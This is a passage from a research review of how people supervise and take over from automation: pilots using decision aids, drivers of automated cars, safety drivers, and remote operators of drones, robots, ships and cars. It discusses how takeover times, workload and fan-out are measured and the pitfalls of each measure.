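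A US Army study also found that extra information on a display can do harm. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 Army aviators do four jobs at once in a simplified cockpit simulation: put out warning lights within five seconds, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on target and balance fuel tanks. When the workload rose too far, software could take over one of the jobs. Only some displays explained what the software was doing and why. The software asked the aviator before taking over in some sessions but not in others.

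The explanations raised workload, although the researchers had expected them to lower it, and the aviators became worse at monitoring the warning lights. The published score for the lights combines accuracy with reaction time, so it doesn't show whether the aviators responded later or missed more lights. When the software asked before taking over, they kept better track of what was going on and relied on it more appropriately. Overall results were best when the software asked first and the display gave no explanations. The task was much simpler than flying, and a crew with minutes to choose an airport has time to read more than someone with five seconds to press a button.

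### Scoring a choice with several good answers

Researchers can measure accuracy only if they know which answers are right, and Zhang and colleagues point out that most diversion decisions have no inherent right or wrong. Before their experiment, they asked four professional pilots how they would handle each scenario. In the heart attack scenario, the four preferred Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife, because they wanted to stay within Europe and expected better medical care there. In the experiment, 31 of 32 pilots chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer, and one chose Faro.

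Accuracy would have been 3 percent if the researchers had used the four pilots' view as the answer key, and 97 percent if they had used Casablanca. A combined score would have been even less useful. The pilot who chose Faro had the baseline version, so under the first key the other three groups would have had no correct answers, and calculating their inverse efficiency would have required dividing by zero.

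Fourteen of the 32 pilots mentioned that they would normally prefer Faro, so they knew the case for it but decided that ten minutes mattered more to a heart-attack patient. Other pilots could reasonably weigh the same facts differently, so disagreement with the answer key would be weak evidence about a pilot's skill.

Researchers can also score how a pilot reached a decision, rather than the decision alone. In the Hamburg closure scenario, Zhang and colleagues counted choosing Hanover as overreliance only if the pilot had not considered the traffic, which they judged from what pilots said while thinking aloud. This is fairer than scoring only the choice of airport, but it can change the result. Seven baseline pilots avoided Hanover, but only five of them gave traffic as a reason. The other two favoured Berlin on other grounds and never examined Hanover closely.

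Seven of the eight pilots in the baseline group avoided Hanover, compared with two of the eight who received recommendations. Five pilots in the baseline group and two in the recommendations group gave traffic as a reason, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Neither measure is clearly better. A pilot who has found a good airport doesn't need to list the faults of another, and some pilots may have considered the traffic without mentioning it.

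Physical measures don't settle which airport was best either. After the double hydraulic failure, the A350 crews' final choices were Keflavik (four crews), Shannon (two), London (two) and Prestwick (one). London had the longest flying time but also the most spare runway. Combining the two measures requires deciding how many extra minutes of flying with damaged hydraulics an extra 100 metres of runway justifies, which depends on the likelihood of a further failure in the air and of running off the end of the runway.

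Researchers can score a manoeuvre by breaking it into steps. Landman and colleagues did this for stall recovery because they thought a single objective criterion was hard to define. Researchers can tell from the flight data whether a pilot met the criterion for each step. But the five pilots who met three fewer criteria when surprised still recovered the aircraft, and adding up the steps would give a forgotten trim adjustment the same weight as failing to push the nose down first.

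Errors of fact are the easiest to score. Choosing a closed airport or a runway too short for the aircraft is wrong whatever the pilot's priorities. In the A350 medical scenario, pilots in two of the nine crews initially chose Lisbon because they had overlooked a notice about the airport, and both crews changed their minds before the run ended. Such errors also have a clear start and end, so a researcher could time them, in this case from when the notice reached the cockpit to when someone dropped Lisbon from the plan.

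## Driving studies of people taking over from automation

Drivers taking over from an automated car usually have seconds to decide, rather than the minutes a pilot has to choose an airport. Most driving studies concern one of two kinds of automation. Under conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film, and the car signals the driver to take over when it reaches a limit. Under assisted driving, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road and step in without waiting for a signal. Safety drivers also have to watch the road, so their job is closer to assisted driving, but many experiments test conditional automation with ordinary drivers.

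### The standard takeover experiment

Laboratories have tended to design their own takeover tests, which makes the results hard to compare. In *PADA-AD Test*, Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022) describe a standard version that they developed in a project for the German car industry. In a simulator, the car drives itself along a three-lane motorway at 100 km/h for about 45 seconds while the driver works on a distracting task. The car then issues a takeover request just as a row of safety beacons appears across the lane 221 metres ahead. The driver has a time budget of 8 seconds before the car would hit them. The driver has to take control, get past the beacons safely and drive by hand to the end of the 2-kilometre section. The full test has 12 such sections and lasts about 15 minutes.

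Making the beacons appear suddenly is unrealistic, but it stops drivers from spotting them early, so timing starts at the same point for everyone. The 12 sections also need different responses. In four of them, the driver does not have to change lanes. In another four, a faster car is approaching from behind in the lane the driver needs, so the driver has to brake and let it pass. In the simpler of these, the other car starts 20 metres back and travels at 113 km/h, so it takes about 5.5 seconds to draw level if the driver doesn't brake. A driver who swerved after one second would have a very short takeover time but might cause a crash.

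In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) used the same 8-second budget in a similar situation. A stationary vehicle blocked the lane while two faster cars approached in the only other lane. The driver could move between the two cars, wait for both to pass, or brake to a stop. The researchers scored a takeover as successful if the driver hit nothing. This score doesn't count near misses, but it also doesn't reward a driver for being quick. In an earlier study with much the same scenario, 59 percent of drivers collided with another vehicle.

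### When a takeover is complete

ISO 21959, an international standard on driver performance and automated driving, defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some end the interval at the first visible sign that the driver is getting ready, such as putting a hand on the wheel or pressing a button. Others end it at the first deliberate input, which they usually detect when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 percent of its travel.

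Suppose a driver touches the wheel 1.2 seconds after the request, looks in the mirror, and starts to steer at 2.8 seconds. The takeover time is 1.2 seconds if it ends when the driver touches the wheel, and 2.8 if it ends when the driver starts to steer. The 1.6 seconds in between include most of the decision. Liang and colleagues prefer to measure until the driver starts to steer, partly because the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations. Getting ready seems to be closer to a reflex. A study that stops timing when the driver touches the wheel could therefore find that a distracting task or a complicated road made no difference, because it leaves out most of the decision.

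The first interpretation also doesn't work for drivers who already have a hand on the wheel. The second can be wrong because a driver who grabs the wheel clumsily can turn it more than 2 degrees by accident.

Even a deliberate input doesn't show that the driver is fully aware of the traffic. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports tests of drivers on a track and on public roads. After a takeover request, the drivers looked at the instrument display, took hold of the wheel, switched off the automation and moved their feet to the pedals, but the order and timing varied between drivers. For up to 15 seconds after the request, they looked at the road ahead less than people who had been driving manually.

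### Slow drivers and missing drivers

Liang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall. The range mostly reflects differences in what researchers asked people to do. A mean of 19.79 seconds is possible only when no danger is imminent, and one of 0.69 seconds suggests an emergency or a very simple response. The 2.72-second average therefore describes no particular situation, so a designer could not use it to set a time budget.

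Takeover times are also right-skewed, with the long tail of slow responses mentioned earlier. Suppose they follow a log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed times, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a median of 2.4. About 1.6 percent of drivers would then take longer than 7 seconds. A designer who assumed a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation would expect only 0.16 percent, a tenth as many.

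Drivers who never respond cause a worse problem, because they have no takeover time to include in the mean. Suppose 20 drivers receive a request, 16 respond after 3 seconds on average, and four never respond. The mean of the recorded times is 3 seconds, although a fifth of the drivers failed to respond. Now suppose that with a louder alert, three of those four also respond, each after 6 seconds. The mean rises to (16 × 3 + 3 × 6) ÷ 19, or about 3.5 seconds, so the louder alert appears to make drivers slower even though it reduces failures from four to one.

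If each run ends 8 seconds after the request, the researcher knows that the four missing times are all longer than 8 seconds. Statisticians call such observations censored. Entering them as exactly 8 seconds gives a mean of 4.0 seconds, which is the lowest the true mean could be. The share of drivers who had taken control by the deadline is more informative, at 80 percent with the first alert and 95 percent with the louder one.

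Published studies sometimes exclude drivers who fail to take over properly. Schnebelen and colleagues recruited 118 people and excluded five for technical problems or improper takeovers, such as losing control of the vehicle or not responding to the request. They wanted to find out which mental abilities predict success, and the exclusions probably made little difference to that. The exclusions would matter more to anyone using the data to estimate how often takeovers fail, because a driver who doesn't respond to the request has failed to take over.

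### Faster takeovers under shorter time budgets

Liang and colleagues report that drivers with longer time budgets generally take over more slowly but better. Drivers with little time tend to overreact, for instance by braking or steering too hard. This fits the evidence-accumulation models described earlier, in which a deadline makes people act on less evidence. Drivers with more time can check their mirrors before moving.

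Li, Xuan and Li (2023), in *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, compared budgets of 3 and 5 seconds. Their 40 drivers sat in a simulated car that was driving itself at 88 km/h towards a vehicle partly blocking the lane. When a voice said "Danger, take over", they had to press a button, steer around the vehicle, return to their lane and switch the automation back on. Each driver did this with both budgets, in light and heavy traffic. The researchers timed each stage separately:

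| Traffic | Budget | Press the button | Avoid the vehicle and return to lane | Switch automation back on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5 s | 1.10 s | 6.9 s | 2.9 s | 10.9 s |
| Light | 3 s | 0.94 s | 7.6 s | 4.4 s | 13.0 s |
| Heavy | 5 s | 1.03 s | 8.8 s | 4.5 s | 14.3 s |
| Heavy | 3 s | 0.88 s | 9.7 s | 7.2 s | 17.7 s |

With the shorter budget, drivers pressed the button about 0.15 seconds sooner but took 2 to 3 seconds longer to complete the whole sequence. In light traffic, they turned the wheel more often while avoiding the vehicle, 13.8 times a minute compared with 8.9. In heavy traffic, the budget made little difference to how often they turned the wheel, perhaps because the other cars already forced them to correct their steering often. Drivers braked 1.1 times a minute in the least urgent condition and 3.1 times in the most urgent.

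Drivers with the 3-second budget pressed the button sooner, but in light traffic they had only 2.1 seconds left afterwards, compared with 3.9 seconds for drivers with the longer budget. Recording only the button press would therefore have made the shorter budget appear to improve performance. A manufacturer could shorten its customers' average takeover time by issuing requests later, but this would make the car more dangerous.

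The final stage is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues told drivers to switch the automation back on immediately, and suggest that those who took longer may have trusted it less after a fright. If so, some of the extra time may reflect a reasonable choice to keep driving by hand. When a driver crashed, they also ended the run and deleted its data. If more drivers crashed with the shorter, 3-second budget, the comparison understates its harm.

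### How long a time budget should be

Researchers often give drivers 7 seconds to take over, but studies recommend anywhere from 5 to 15. According to Liang and colleagues, one study found that 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. Other studies found that 7 seconds left drivers with poor situation awareness or was too short for most drivers in real takeovers. Recommendations also depend on researchers' goals. Older people in one experiment preferred having 45 seconds rather than 15, while researchers who wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe considered 10 seconds acceptable.

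Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should set the budget for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver starts to act. It allows for steering around the hazard and for errors in the prediction. In the studies compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, so the buffer makes up more than two-thirds of a typical recommended budget.

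They also propose that takeover quality follows an upside-down U. It is poor when the driver has too little time, improves as the budget grows, and then slowly declines. The evidence for the initial improvement is good, but the decline is less certain because they sketched the curve from earlier findings and have not yet fitted it to data. They expect safety to stay high with long budgets, and the decline to come mainly from lower comfort and efficiency. A very early request could still pose some danger if drivers mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

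The formula for the time budget is also somewhat circular, because drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. If a car predicts a takeover time of 3 seconds and adds a 6-second buffer, the driver may take 4 seconds because there is no hurry. The car would then have to predict how the driver would respond to the budget itself, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between the budget and takeover time needs more research.

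### Failures without an alert

In a silent failure, the automation goes wrong without warning the driver, so there is no request from which to measure takeover time. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of such failures with 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds. Participants watched a simulated car steer itself around a bend at 8 metres per second, about 18 miles per hour. A few seconds into each 15-second trial, the software began to steer slightly wrongly, and the car drifted towards the edge of the road. Participants took control by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. Each did 192 trials, half of them while listening for target letters in a stream of speech.

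The researchers set the severity of each failure by how long the car would take to leave the road if nobody acted. They then measured how much of that time was left when the participant took over. On average, without the listening task,

time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available

with all times in seconds. The response time is the time available minus the time left. The formula gives these averages for the four failures that participants saw most often:

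| Time available | Response time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

The same people took about five times as long to respond to the mildest failure as to the most severe, yet they had more than three times as much time left when they responded. Each extra second of available time added 0.64 seconds to the response time and 0.36 seconds to this safety margin. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers respond to error accumulated over time, so a small drift has to continue for longer before they act.

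The listening task reduced the time left by about 0.1 seconds and made responses more variable. Participants also turned the wheel about 12 percent less than they would have with the same time left but no listening task, although starting late meant they needed to turn it more.

In about 14 percent of the trials, the participant had not taken over when the trial ended. Mole and colleagues treated these response times as censored, so their averages allow for responses that would have come later. They discarded a further 2.5 percent of trials, in which the participant took over before anything had gone wrong. In a study of supervision, those trials would count as correct actions wrongly stopped. Every trial contained a failure, though some were negligible, so a person who took over a few seconds into every trial would have done well. The experiment therefore can't show how well participants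 could tell faulty steering from correct steering.

Differences between the same person's trials accounted for 61 percent of the predicted variation in safety margins, and differences between people accounted for 35 percent. A single trial is therefore a poor guide to how well someone supervises, since a driver who responds slowly in one trial could easily be among the fastest in another.

The researchers used their results to predict how often drivers would leave the road. They assumed that anyone with less than half a second left would be too late. If the car would leave the road in 2 seconds, they predicted failure in 1.3 percent of cases without the listening task and 4.4 percent with it. They consider these rates a best case, since participants expected the failures, had no other traffic to deal with and kept their eyes on the road. Earlier research suggests that people who have never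 experienced a takeover respond about a second later. Adding that second raised the predicted failure rate to more than 75 percent on typical bends on rural roads and motorways. That figure is extrapolated from 20 people, but it shows how little spare time the drivers had.

### Starting the clock at the surprise

The experimenters in Leeds knew when the steering went wrong because they had programmed the fault. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that in real traffic there is often no clear event at which to start timing. A car on a side road may be in view for ten seconds before it becomes obvious that it won't give way. Engström and colleagues proposed in 2022 that timing should start at the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expects. Brake lights on the car in front would therefore start the timing on an open motorway, but not at a red light, where the driver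 expects them.

In a simple version of this approach, analysts watch a video of the event and mark two moments. The first is when surprising evidence appears, and the second is when the danger has become unmistakable. The interval between them is the ramp-up time. In 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from everyday driving in the United States, the best fit was

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

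again in seconds. If the car in front brakes hard and the ramp-up takes half a second, the predicted response time is 0.9 seconds. If the car slows gently and the ramp-up takes 3 seconds, it is 2.0 seconds. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) gives the same explanation as the Leeds experiment for why people respond faster when a conflict develops faster.

This approach can time responses when there is no alert, but the starting point depends on an analyst's judgement of what a driver would expect. Ramp-up time also explained only about 30 percent of the variation in response times. The analysts excluded drivers who looked away or never responded, so the formula describes only attentive drivers who responded.

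Waymo uses a model of this kind, representing a driver who is never tired or distracted, as a benchmark for its own software. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) reports that the software avoided more collisions than the model driver did in simulated versions of fatal crashes. That comparison concerns a person who is driving. A person who is supervising may expect the car to deal with a hazard and be surprised only when it fails to react, by which time much of the time budget may have gone.

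### Drivers who were watching and still crashed

Experiments on a Swedish test track support this explanation. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably for 30 minutes. The car in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary object, and the automation did not respond. Of the 76 drivers who faced the object in two of the experiments, 21 (28 percent) hit it while looking at it. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between 19 and 39 percent.

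The object was either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, and participants were driving at up to 70 km/h. The crashes happened despite several precautions. The researchers had told all the drivers that the system had limits and that they were responsible for intervening. Most had received classroom training that included objects in the lane as an example. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, and some drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

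Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used videos of the same 76 drivers to record when each driver showed surprise, touched the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every stage, and some never touched the wheel at all. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them respond sooner. Drivers showed surprise earlier for the inflatable car than for the bag, but steered at about the same time for both.

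Latency again depends on when timing starts. Drivers could first see the object about 11 seconds before reaching it. The car in front hid it about 3 seconds later, and it reappeared about 3 seconds before they reached it. A driver who steered one second before reaching the object would have a latency of 10 seconds from first sight or 2 seconds from the reappearance. Pipkorn and colleagues avoided this choice by measuring how long before reaching the object each driver responded, which shows directly how late the response was.

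Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, and 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Drivers gave these answers after the event, however, and someone who has just hit a garbage bag has an obvious reason to say they trusted the car to avoid it. The answers are still consistent with the videos, since a driver who looks at an object and doesn't reach for the wheel probably expects the car to deal with it.

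Cameras in many cars now check whether the driver's eyes are on the road. This check would have recorded these drivers as attentive until they crashed. It can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, but not whether a driver who is looking at the road understands that they need to take over.

### Simulators and real vehicles

Drivers did much better on the test track when they received a takeover request. In Pipkorn's later experiments, some drivers used a system that took full responsibility for driving and issued a request before the same kind of event, and none of them crashed. The request was a clear instruction and came early enough for them to be driving by hand when the object appeared. These drivers also had a different kind of automation and a different understanding of their role, so the request may not explain the whole improvement.

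Pipkorn could not confirm the severe delays and poor driving that simulator studies had found after a period of automated driving. Simulators might exaggerate these problems because they provide weaker visual cues and often no sense of motion, and because participants may take more risks when they know they can't get hurt. Researchers also save their most dangerous scenarios for simulators, because trying them on a road would be unethical, so the difference in results may come partly from the scenarios.

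The evidence from real vehicles is less reassuring about assisted driving, in which the car does not ask the driver to take over. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, reports that drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, with assistance than when driving manually. The crashes on the Swedish track happened in a real car under similar conditions. Results from both simulators and real cars show that drivers can respond badly when nothing tells them to act. The results differ mainly for drivers who receive an early request to take over.

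*A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* describes a matched comparison in which drivers switched between automated and manual control about 30 percent faster on the road than in a simulator. A handover that took 6 seconds in the simulator would take about 4.2 seconds on the road. David Woods believes the opposite is true of pilots, who he thinks respond more slowly in real events than in simulators. Both could be right, because the drivers were making routine handovers and Woods was describing emergencies. Neither difference can be used as a general correction for simulator results.

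### From ordinary drivers to safety drivers

The participants in these studies were mostly ordinary drivers, and in several cases students or university staff. Safety drivers should recognise a fault faster, because they are trained, know that the car is a prototype and are not allowed to read or watch films. The drivers who crashed on the Swedish track had seen the car perform well for half an hour and concluded that it would keep doing so, while safety drivers have reason to expect mistakes. But safety drivers may also see the same car perform well for weeks, and could come to the same conclusion.

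Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, studied drivers whose task was closer to a safety driver's. Two experienced drivers, fully briefed beforehand, supervised two production cars with assisted driving on a closed track in China. The cars approached sharp bends and stationary obstacles based on real accidents. Neither car issued a takeover request, although they gave other warnings in some runs. The researchers therefore measured the time from the warning to the takeover, and concluded that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds when they have to control the car's speed and 1.87 seconds when they have to steer.

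These figures are weak evidence of what drivers need. They come from two people and average only three runs of each scenario, and an average doesn't show the minimum a driver needs. The test plan also affected the timing, because it required the driver to wait until 2 seconds before a collision to intervene if the car neither warned of an obstacle nor responded to it. A long delay may therefore show that the driver was following instructions. Some safety drivers also wait deliberately because their employers want them to let the software continue for as long as it is safe, since engineers learn more from a fault that has had time to develop. Their response times include this waiting, and a log doesn't distinguish it from inattention.

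Safety drivers also supervise for longer than the participants in these studies, in shifts that can last for hours. The Leeds trials lasted 15 seconds each, participants in the 3- and 5-second experiment drove for about eight minutes, and the Swedish drivers waited half an hour for one event. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people watching for rare signals on a clock-like dial missed more of them after the first half-hour. Liang and colleagues note that prolonged passive monitoring can tire a driver who isn't sleepy, and that fatigue leaves less mental capacity for regaining situation awareness. Results from the first few minutes of supervision may therefore overstate how well a safety driver would do late in a shift.

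Measuring this decline with realistic faults would take a very large study. If safety drivers missed 5 percent of faults in the first hour of a shift and 10 percent in the last, researchers would need about 430 faults in each of those hours to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At one staged fault an hour, they would have to observe about 430 shifts. Staging more faults would shorten the study, but it would give the drivers more to do and might keep them alert.

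## Simulator studies of remote operators

A safety driver watches one car all the time, but a remote operator may be responsible for several vehicles and can work on only one at a time. A vehicle that needs help may therefore have to wait until the operator notices the problem or finishes with another vehicle. Much of the research on these waits uses simulated military drones and small robots, because armed forces want one person to control several aircraft rather than needing several people for each.

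### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can operate without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level, including the time to understand the problem, choose a solution and enter the commands. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied ground robots, used the two to estimate fan-out, the number of similar vehicles one person can handle:

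fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While it flies alone, the operator can attend to six others for 20 seconds each, so fan-out is 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7 drones. But an operator with seven drones would be busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. The operator would be busy 57 percent of the time with four of these drones and 71 percent with five.

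The formula also assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 20 seconds for attention, fan-out falls to 120 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 4.

A drone may wait in a queue while the operator handles another, or because the operator has not noticed or understood that something is wrong. Queues can form even when the operator makes no mistakes, and a second operator would shorten them. Reducing the second kind of delay is more likely to require a better alert or an operator with more attention to spare.

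The adjusted formula treats both kinds of waiting alike. An idle operator who overlooks a drone wastes the time it spends waiting. But while a drone waits in a queue, the operator is working on another one, so the formula counts the same seconds as both interaction and waiting. Cummings and Mitchell intend the result only as an upper limit, but counting time twice could make that limit too low.

Waiting time also depends on how many vehicles the operator has. Suppose the operator notices every request at once, and neglect and interaction times follow exponential distributions (a common assumption in queueing theory) with means of 120 and 20 seconds. The average wait is then 32 seconds with seven drones and 11 seconds with four. The adjusted formula gives a fan-out of 3.3 in the first case and 4.9 in the second, although the operator and the type of drone are the same.

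### Testing the formula with robots in a maze

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared such estimates with what people could manage. Twelve people supervised simulated teams of two, four, six and eight robots, which had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze and get out. The operator chose each robot's destination and could change its route. Before a robot could pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map, a task that stood in for examining camera images. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze at the end.

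People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but no more with eight. Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, though they tended to fetch objects from deeper in the maze. These larger teams also left more robots behind. Overall, people did best with four to six robots.

The basic formula gave an estimate in that range only when the researchers used measurements from teams of six or eight robots. Measurements from smaller teams gave lower estimates because neglect time rose sharply with team size. Operators with two robots had time to spare and kept correcting the robots' routes, which cut many neglect periods short, whereas operators with eight sent the robots on longer journeys and left them alone until they arrived. Neglect time therefore depended on how busy the operator was as well as on how capable the robots were.

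Adding waiting time made the estimates more consistent but too low. Crandall and Cummings tried four methods in all, and none consistently predicted the best team size. So a company could not safely use a test with two vehicles to calculate how many more its operators could handle.

Average interaction time was about 2.3 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. But as the team grew, people became worse at choosing which robot to help next, according to the researchers' computer model of good strategy. Interaction time alone would have made people seem to cope slightly better with the larger team.

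### Where automation saved time and where it cost time

Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of decision support with four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Of the 12 participants, nine were serving officers or officer trainees. Each completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four displays:

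| Display | Help it gave |
|---|---|
| Manual | A text table of the schedule, including each drone's next expected action |
| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and recommended changes |
| Super active | The timeline, with software that armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds |

Once people had selected a drone with a problem, they dealt with it faster using the active or super active display than using either of the other two. But in the session with 13 events, people using the active display did worst. Their drones waited longer, both in queues and unnoticed, than the drones of people using the super active display.

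The active display warned of busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead and suggested moving the time of an attack to ease them. People became fixated on these future problems and overlooked drones that already needed help. The software also handled only one conflict at a time, so accepting its suggestion sometimes created another conflict. The display helped people with individual drones but gave them the extra job of perfecting the schedule.

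Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, give a fuller account of the same experiment, including how each kind of waiting was related to the mission score:

| Why the drone was waiting | Average time per session | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|
| The operator was working on its problem | 82 s | −0.26 |
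| The operator was busy with another drone | 35 s | −0.59 |
| The operator had not noticed the problem | 264 s | −0.89 |

Operators' scores were very strongly related to how long drones went unnoticed, but had no statistically significant relationship with how long operators took to deal with a drone after selecting it. Timing only from the moment of selection would have missed most of the delay and the part most closely related to success. Some of the correlation between score and waiting time is built into the measures, because a missed target both lost points and added 30 seconds of waiting.

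Including waiting time reduced the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The reduction was smallest with the super active display, which gave the operator the most help. With only three people per display, one unusually good or bad operator could have changed these comparisons considerably.

The most serious errors were attacks on targets that the operator had been told to leave alone. Participants made eight of these errors, one in the sessions with seven events and the rest in the sessions with 13. According to the report's summary, these errors were more common with the super active display, but the results chapter shows no significant difference between displays, and eight errors are too few to rank four displays.

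The super active display saved the operator time by automating the action, but it made inattention more dangerous. An operator who stops paying attention while using the manual display usually does not attack a target, whereas with the super active display the software may still fire.

Software can also choose which vehicle the operator should help next. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, calculated a good order for helping eight robots in the maze task. Their model predicted that following this order would raise the score by nearly three points. Twelve people then tried choosing robots themselves, choosing with recommendations, and letting the software choose.

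Scores did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. Each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer when the software chose the robot than when people chose it themselves, partly because people sometimes had to work out what was happening with a robot they had not picked. People who choose for themselves may do some of this thinking before they click on the robot, so logged interaction times would not include it.

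The same study shows how easily equipment can affect a measure of human speed. Between two experiments, a computer upgrade made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, and people's average time to find a city on the map fell from 20 to 15 seconds. The researchers had to correct their model before they could test its predictions.

### Advising automated cars

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) studied a job closer to that of a robotaxi company's remote staff. In a simulator, 23 people guided between one and four automated cars through roadworks. The cars all requested help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them through. The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, but did not check whether the participant's route would work.

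Participants guided the cars by drawing a path with the mouse, clicking a series of waypoints, or choosing from paths that the car suggested. At the normal zoom level, guiding one car through took at least ten drawn paths, seven sets of waypoints or three choices. Participants missed more requests when more cars asked for help, and the increase was steepest when they drew paths. Average workload ratings on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four.

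The researchers also measured "neglected time", the time during which a stopped car needed instructions and the participant was not working on its request. This corresponds to waiting time in the fan-out formula, not to neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can manage alone. Neglected time rose with the number of cars and was shortest with suggested paths.

The experiment shows that choosing a good suggestion takes less effort than drawing a path. Because the suggested paths always included one that worked, it does not show how often people would notice that every suggestion was bad. Noticing this matters more if the car requests help because its own planning is unreliable.

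Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be suitable, and they narrow the range further because, they say, satisfaction peaked at two. But lower scores on their scale mean higher satisfaction. The average was −0.86 with one request and 0.47 with two, so participants seem to have been less satisfied with two.

None of these experiments separately timed how long a person needs to understand an unfamiliar scene before deciding. Cummings and Mitchell call this time cognitive reorientation. They say they could not isolate it because their software recorded when a person started working on a drone, but the mouse movements did not show when that person had understood the problem. In the roadworks experiment, each participant handled 30 requests at the same site or its mirror image, so the scene soon became familiar.

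The extra 1.6 seconds in the maze task is a rough clue, but those operators could see the whole team on a map before the software chose a robot. A remote operator who opens a video feed from an unknown street has more to work out. Researchers could measure how long that takes by using the method from face-matching experiments, which is to show the scene for a limited time, hide it and ask for a decision. The viewing time beyond which accuracy stops improving would show how long people need for that type of scene.

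### Supervising one ship or three

The operator of an autonomous ship may have longer to respond than a driver, but may also have to notice the problem without an alert. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) presented 32 people with two emergencies in a simulator. The automation detected the first emergency and handed over control, but participants had to detect the second themselves and take over.

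Participants supervised one vessel or three and had 20 or 60 seconds to act. They performed worse when they supervised three vessels, had only 20 seconds or lacked a decision support system. Some were navigators and others played video games, but neither group did better.

The researchers also varied whether people monitored the vessels for 5 or 30 minutes before an emergency. This affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Performance could still decline over a full shift, since Mackworth's observers began missing more signals only after the first half-hour.

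The experiment varied five conditions with two settings each, which gives 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. Each main comparison was therefore presumably between two groups of 16, and only eight people would have had both three vessels and 20 seconds. Eight is a small group for testing whether a short time budget does more harm when there are more vessels, which a control centre would need to know. Everyone also faced the handover first, so practice may have made the second emergency seem easier to detect than it was.

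### Driving a vehicle through a network

A remote driver steers, accelerates and brakes over the network, while a remote adviser suggests what to do and the vehicle carries it out. Network delay affects the two jobs differently because a driver continually adjusts the controls in response to the screen.

Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, had 25 people remotely drive a simulated car past roadworks, pedestrians, a faulty railway crossing and other obstacles. The researchers added 100 or 300 milliseconds of delay and used two levels of video compression. Even with no added delay, about 413 milliseconds passed between a steering input and its effect on the screen, so the total delays were about 0.5 and 0.7 seconds. At 20 km/h, a car travels almost 4 metres in 0.7 seconds, and the driver may turn the wheel again before seeing the effect of the first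 turn.

With the longer of the two added delays, participants reversed the steering wheel more often but did not drive significantly slower. The estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.7 to 7.6 times. Although this increase was not statistically significant, it is not evidence that the extra delay was safe, because the interval includes both a somewhat lower crash rate and a much higher one.

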